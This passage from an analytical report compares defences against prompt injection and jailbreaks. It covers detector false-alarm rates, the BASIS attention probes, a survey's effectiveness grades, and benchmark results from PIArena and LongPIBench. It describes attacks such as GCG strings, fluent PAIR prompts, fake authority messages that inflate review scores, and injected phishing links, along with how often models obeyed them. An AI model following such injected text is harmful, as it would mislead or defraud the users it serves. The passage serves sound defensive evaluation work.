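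The same problem appears in real web traffic. *BrowseSafe++* started with 1.15 million candidate pages. The browser agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them, and Chen and colleagues took the rest from pages that matched simple text patterns. The three large models confirmed injections in only 5.3% of the pages left after deduplication. Even if the classifier had flagged every confirmed page, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct. The large models may have missed some attacks, but they would have had to miss a great many for that share to be much higher.

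One response is to run a cheap filter first and apply a stronger check only to what it flags. In the example, the stronger check would process about 10,000 requests instead of a million. If it had the same error rates as the filter and its errors were independent of the filter's, it would leave 81 real alarms and 100 false ones, so about 45% would be real. BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the large models, so the saving could be considerable. But the second check cannot catch attacks that the filter missed, and both are likely to wrongly flag some of the same harmless texts.

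Another reply is to judge users by many requests instead of one. If the million requests come from 20,000 users who send 50 each, and ten of those users send ten attacks each, the service could investigate anyone with at least five flags. With independent errors, an honest user has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of reaching five flags, so the service would investigate about three honest users and almost certainly all ten attackers.

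In practice, a detector's errors are not independent. A nurse who often asks about overdoses may set off the same false alarm every day, and the rule would single out that nurse. Judging users also does not stop an attacker who tries only once. For indirect injection, it would blame the user, who is the victim, so the operator would have to keep records on the website or sender that supplied the text instead.

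### What should follow an alarm?

Refusal suits a jailbreak but is less satisfactory for indirect injection, because the user asked for something legitimate. Zhuowen Liu describes two usual responses in agents, dropping the flagged tool output or stopping to ask a person, and counts the user's task as lost in both cases. Human review is also slow. One reviewer would need about a month to check the roughly 10,000 alarms in the example at one minute each.

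Ideally, the software would remove the injection and finish the task with the clean data, a recovery that Liu and colleagues found missing in 2023. This requires the start and end positions of the injected text, which a single score for a whole page does not provide.

BASIS, the method that Qin and colleagues proposed in August 2026, tries to avoid unnecessary refusals by predicting whether the model would obey the injection. It uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the model at a given point. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of influence. For each head, BASIS computes

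$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}} + \epsilon}$$

where $S_{\text{ins}}$ and $S_{\text{data}}$ are the shares of attention that go to the developer's instruction and to the data, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A low value means that the head is attending mostly to the data.

Two simple classifiers, called probes, use these values before the model writes anything. The existence probe estimates whether the data contains an injection, and the breach probe estimates whether the model would follow it. BASIS rejects the input only if both estimates exceed their thresholds, so the task goes ahead if the model seems likely to resist the injection.

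In a test of sentiment analysis with Qwen3-8B, the model resisted 322 of 500 attacks even with the baseline template, the plainest of the six sets of instructions tested. A detector that rejected every injection would have refused all 322 needlessly. BASIS refused 12.4% of them and let through successful attacks amounting to 1.6% of the 500. With the strongest template, the model resisted every attack and BASIS refused nothing. BASIS did worse on average across six models and four tasks, where it refused 18.4% of the attacks that the models would have resisted (30.7% in translation) and caught about 93% of those that would have succeeded.

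*BrowseSafe++* provides separate evidence that a model able to recognise an injection may still follow it. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model identified it as an attack when asked in a separate test.

BASIS needs access to the model's attention values, so a company that uses a model through an ordinary API could not use it. Its probes also need examples of attacks that succeeded and failed on that model. Letting through an injection that the model resisted carries some risk in an agent, because the agent may read the same text again at a later step, after a different instruction. The software would have to repeat the check at each step, and it could still record the attempt for someone to investigate.

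## Can the surveys' effectiveness ratings be trusted?

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal end their survey with a table that matches 16 defences to ten attacks and grades how well each defence works.

| Defence | Attacks it is matched with | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Adversarial input, jailbreaking, prompt injection | Moderate |
| Retokenisation | Adversarial input, jailbreaking, prompt injection | High |
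| Delimiters | Adversarial input, jailbreaking, prompt injection | Moderate |
| Sandwich prevention | Prompt injection | Moderate |
| Instructional prevention | Prompt injection | Moderate |
| Embedding purification | Backdoors | Moderate |
| SmoothLLM | Jailbreaking | High |
| Dimensional masking | Embedding inversion | High |
| Differential privacy | Gradient leakage, membership inference | Low, high |
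| Fine-tuning | Backdoors | High |
| Perplexity detection | Jailbreaking, prompt injection, data extraction | Moderate |
| Asking a model | Prompt injection | Moderate |
| Checking the response | Prompt injection | Moderate |
| Perturbation | Backdoors | Moderate |
| Masking-differential prompting | Backdoors | Moderate |
| Anomaly detection | Data poisoning | High |

### What the grades are based on

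The grades rest mostly on arguments from principle. Fine-tuning "could, in principle, be highly effective" against backdoors, and anomaly detection can be highly effective against poisoning if the detection techniques are advanced enough. Almost any defence would earn a high grade on those terms. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal explain in their conclusion that a highly effective defence is one that developers can make as sophisticated as the attacker requires. Since "high" describes what a defence might become, a company choosing a filter can't use the grade to judge how well the existing version works.

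The survey grades defences as moderate mostly because a clever attacker could get around them, but this is also true of several defences it grades as high. It reports no common test or success rates to support the grades. It says differential privacy has proved weak against gradient leakage in practice, but gives no figures.

Differential privacy is also the only defence with a separate grade for each attack. Perplexity detection has one grade for three attacks, although detecting a string of nonsense is very different from detecting a polite request for someone's telephone number. The table also omits some matches between defences and attacks. It matches response checking only with prompt injection, although the survey's entry on that defence includes safety classifiers such as Llama Guard, which suit jailbreaks.

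### Comparing the grades with measurements

The survey rates retokenisation as highly effective and paraphrasing as moderately effective, but two studies it cites found the opposite order. In their 2023 benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that paraphrasing stopped more prompt injections than retokenisation did, and concluded that no existing preventive defence was sufficient.

The other study, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023), tested both methods against GCG, the jailbreak that adds a computer-generated string to a request. On Vicuna, an open model, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 52% with retokenisation and to 5% with paraphrasing. On another model, Guanaco, it fell from about 95% to 52% with retokenisation and to 33% with paraphrasing. On a third, Falcon, the rate rose from 70% to 78% with retokenisation.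 Paraphrasing also reduced the quality of ordinary answers by roughly 10% to 15%.

SmoothLLM's high grade is fair for GCG. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, on average across four models, 0.75% of GCG attacks succeeded against the defence. PAIR attacks, whose prompts read like ordinary English, succeeded 21.25% of the time on average and 47% of the time on one model.

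In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested SmoothLLM and five other defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. SmoothLLM's formal guarantee does not cover such prompts, because the attack lies in the meaning of the whole text. SmoothLLM's character changes increased the attacks' success rate. Jain and colleagues had seen a similar effect with retokenisation, which raised the share of harmful requests that Vicuna answered from 6% to 11% when no attack string was attached. Models seem to be worse at refusing garbled requests.

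Perplexity detection has the widest spread of results. The filter that Jain and colleagues tested caught nearly every GCG string, but it also flagged about 6% of harmless prompts, or 9% in its windowed version. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that a similar filter let 0.5% of GCG attacks and 35.75% of PAIR attacks succeed. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, perplexity detection caught nothing in 3,000 records. That result partly follows from their definition, which limits the study to jailbreaks with ordinary perplexity, but the prompts were already circulating publicly. A rating of "moderate" doesn't help anyone decide whether to install the filter, even if it might be a reasonable average of these results.

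Other high ratings are harder to check. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal cite no detection rate for anomaly detection, so its rating rests only on the argument from principle. Fine-tuning is also rated high, but in experiments by Hu and colleagues, backdoors survived a full course of clean training. Differential privacy deserves its high rating against membership inference only when $\varepsilon$ is small.

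### PIArena

Newer benchmarks run many defences under the same conditions. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, April 2026) tested eight defences against prompt injection on 13 datasets covering question answering, information extraction, summarising, retrieval and code completion. A language model wrote injected instructions to suit each text. The instructions were for the application to add a phishing link, promote a product, tell users that their access had been blocked, or report an invented system failure. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and a manual check found 98 of 100 judgements correct.

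Four of the defences are preventive. PISanitizer, DataFilter and PromptArmor (a research method that shares its name with the security company) clean the text before the main model reads it, while SecAlign++ is an improved form of SecAlign training. The other four are detectors. Geng and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then tried the same defences on older benchmarks.

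In the table, usefulness is the average score on the user's tasks when there is no attack. The other columns give the share of attacks that succeeded. "Plain" means the injected instruction on its own, and "combined" is the strongest attack from the 2023 benchmark. SEP covers general tasks, AgentDojo covers agents that use tools, and WASP covers web agents.

| Defence | Usefulness | PIArena: plain | PIArena: combined | 2023 benchmark | SEP | AgentDojo | WASP |
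|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 56% | 72% | 44% | 72% | 42% | 37% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 11% | 4% | 4% | 3% | 7% | 38% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 4% | 7% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 37% | 22% | 7% | 1% | 8% | 27% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 50% | 58% | 31% | 69% | 6% | 37% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 26% | 12% | 0% | 29% | 32% | 25% |
| Prompt Guard | 66% | 30% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 2% |
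| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 27% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 0% |

(The paper's prose gives higher success rates for DataFilter and PromptArmor, but those numbers match the usefulness scores in its table and are probably a copying error.)

Results carry over poorly from one benchmark to another. PISanitizer would rate highly on almost every benchmark except WASP, where it made no difference. DataSentinel stopped every attack on the 2023 benchmark, which several of its developers had also built, but let through between a quarter and a third of attacks on SEP, AgentDojo and WASP. Attention Tracker's results against attacks were almost perfect, but it rejected so much harmless text that the application was close to useless.

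SecAlign++ was the most consistent defence, but the agent using it completed only 19% of the user's tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 52% for the undefended agent. The defence may not explain the whole gap, because the undefended agent ran on GPT-4o, which SecAlign++ could not have used since it requires retraining the model. A larger model with similar training lost no usefulness on AgentDojo in its developers' own tests.

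An attack's success depends on the model as well as the defence. On one question-answering dataset, plain injections succeeded 92% of the time against GPT-4o, 83% against Gemini 3 Pro, 70% against GPT-5 and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 also answered the user's question correctly in 81% of all the attacked prompts, so it must have done both tasks in at least 51% of them. Newer models have since replaced all four and may do better.

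Geng and colleagues also tested attacks that plant a false answer to the user's question, as in the earlier example of the supplier's wrong bank details. These attacks succeeded 81% of the time both without a defence and with PIGuard, and 58% of the time with SecAlign++. They may contain no instruction, in which case a detector trained to find instructions has nothing to detect. Removing the false statement would require knowing that it is false.

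### LongPIBench

Most of these benchmarks use short texts. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, August 2026) used documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. A model had to review a research paper, screen a CV, review a code change or summarise an email thread. The attacker wanted, respectively, a high rating, a place on the shortlist, approval of the code or a link in the summary. Each task had 100 documents generated with GPT-5, and a second set came from real sources such as rejected conference papers and Enron's emails.

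The main attack was a message claiming to come from someone in authority, such as the conference organisers. The table gives the average success rate over the four tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, next to the same defences' results on two short benchmarks.

| Defence | 2023 benchmark | AgentDojo | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 28% | 98% |
| Instructional prevention | 59% | 27% | 98% |
| Delimiters | 63% | 28% | 96% |
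| Sandwich prevention | 61% | 28% | 96% |
| SecInfer | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| PromptLocate | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| Meta-SecAlign, 8 billion parameters | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The survey by Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal gives the first three defences moderate effectiveness ratings, but in these tests they did almost nothing, even on the short benchmarks. The last three defences went from perfect scores to frequent failure.

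This comparison exaggerates the effect of length, although length clearly matters. Liu and colleagues describe the attack as the same throughout, but their figures for long documents match their results for the authority message, while the short benchmarks used the combined attack. A separate test changed only the amount of text. When the model was given only a paper's abstract, Meta-SecAlign stopped every attack. With two more sections, 2% of attacks succeeded, and with the full paper, 78% did. The 78% seems to be the average over all four tasks, since the result for paper review alone is 100%.

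Training can also make a model more vulnerable on unfamiliar material. On real CVs, the attack succeeded 42% of the time against the ordinary model and every time against the Meta-SecAlign version. Liu and colleagues caution that their results apply to the 8-billion-parameter version and may not hold for the stronger 70-billion-parameter one.

The detectors were no better. DataSentinel, which had raised almost no false alarms in its developers' tests, flagged between 54% and 100% of the clean documents, depending on the task. Known-answer detection flagged all of them. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 41% to 95%, although its larger version had rarely flagged harmless tool outputs in Zhuowen Liu's test. PIShield raised no false alarms but missed between 13% and 85% of the attacks. Splitting the documents into short segments led to fewer missed attacks but more false alarms.

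Newer models were still vulnerable. The authority message succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6, while the attacker's preferred outcome occurred 8% of the time without an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted single attempts far better in Anthropic's comparison of agents. An inflated review score is probably harder for a model to recognize as an attack than an instruction to send away private files.

LongPIBench does not measure how much the preventive defences reduce usefulness, and with 100 documents per task, its margin of error can reach about ten percentage points. The LongPIBench team also developed PromptLocate, the best defence in the table, just as Geng helped develop PISanitizer. But both teams published serious failures of their own methods, which makes favouritism less of a worry.

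### What a usable rating would say

A survey could use existing results to replace SmoothLLM's "high" grade with separate success rates for GCG and PAIR, the settings used (ten copies of each prompt, with 5% of the characters changed), and the loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. This would be less convenient than a single grade but more useful to developers.

A rating needs to include the attack and model used in the test, because a defence that works well in one test can be useless against a different attack or on a different model. It also needs to include the number of attempts, because an attack that rarely succeeds on a single try can be likely to succeed over many. A detector's rating should include the false positive rate on material similar to the buyer's own, and a preventive defence's rating should include how much the defence reduces the model's ordinary performance.

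Researchers disagree more about how much the attacker should be assumed to know. Security researchers usually expect a defence to withstand someone who knows how it works and adapts to it. Tests with such attackers have generally found that defences stop far fewer attacks than fixed tests suggest. Jain and colleagues argue that assuming the attacker has full access to a defence is too demanding a standard for a hosted service whose filters and weights are secret. They would rather limit how much computation the attacker can use, because a defence that makes attacks require much more computation still has value.

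Testing only against fixed attacks is reasonable for a secret filter, provided this limit is stated with the rating. It is less convincing for a detector that anyone can download and study. Adaptive tests should be the normal standard for claims that a defence is secure, and results from fixed attacks should be reported as a minimum requirement. A poor result against fixed attacks is still informative, because a defence that fails against prompts copied from public websites would also fail an adaptive test.

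### What the survey's table is good for

Even without its grades, the table is useful for seeing which defences researchers have proposed for which attacks. Prompt injection has eight listed defences, jailbreaking five and backdoors four. Data poisoning, gradient leakage, data extraction, membership inference and embedding inversion have one each, and model inversion has none. The one defence against gradient leakage has a low grade. Most of the listed defences therefore won't help someone responsible for a hospital's records.

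An empty cell may only mean that the survey left something out. Researchers had already proposed countermeasures to model inversion. Differential privacy should also make it harder to extract a text that appears in only one record, but the table doesn't match it with data extraction. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal are also more cautious in their conclusion than in their grades. They write that only a handful of defences are highly effective and that skilled attackers can exploit the limitations of most others.

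### Do several weak defences make a strong one?

Since no single defence is reliable, developers often use several. If an attack has to get past two defences, $A$ and $B$, the chance that both fail is

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}) = P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ has failed})$$

If defences $A$ and $B$ each miss 20% of attacks and their failures are independent, 4% of attacks get past both. But the attacks that $A$ misses may also be the hardest for $B$, in which case $B$ would miss more than 20% of them and more than 4% of all attacks would get past both.

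Suppose half the attacks are computer-generated strings and half are fluent prompts, and each of two defences misses 2% of the strings and 38% of the fluent prompts. Each defence then misses 20% of attacks overall. If their failures were independent across all attacks, together they would miss 4%. If their failures are independent only within each group, together they miss 7.2%. If the same prompts defeat both defences, the second adds nothing and together they miss 20%. An attacker who learns that fluent prompts work better will also stop sending strings.

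The audit by Pratap and colleagues suggests that such overlap is common. Several of the defences they tested rely on an attack being a short, odd piece of text that software can notice, delete or disrupt. A fluent role-play request has none of these features, so stacking those defences would help much less than multiplying their failure rates implies. Geng and colleagues note that OpenAI deployed GPT-5 with several layers of defence, yet plain injections still succeeded 70% of the time in their test. They did not measure what each layer contributed.

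Layering defences can also increase false alarms. Two detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless texts will together flag almost 10% if their errors are independent and either one can block a text. Jain and colleagues suggest using a perplexity filter to decide which prompts to paraphrase instead of which to reject, so that a false alarm only makes the user's answer slightly worse. However, an attack that gets past the filter is never paraphrased, so this combination protects usefulness more than it improves security.

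Layering defences makes more sense when they fail for different reasons. A persuasive message may defeat a model's training against injected instructions, but it has no particular advantage against a rule that stops the model from emailing strangers. Developers should still test the defences together against the same attacks, because they can't tell from separate success rates how much the failures overlap.
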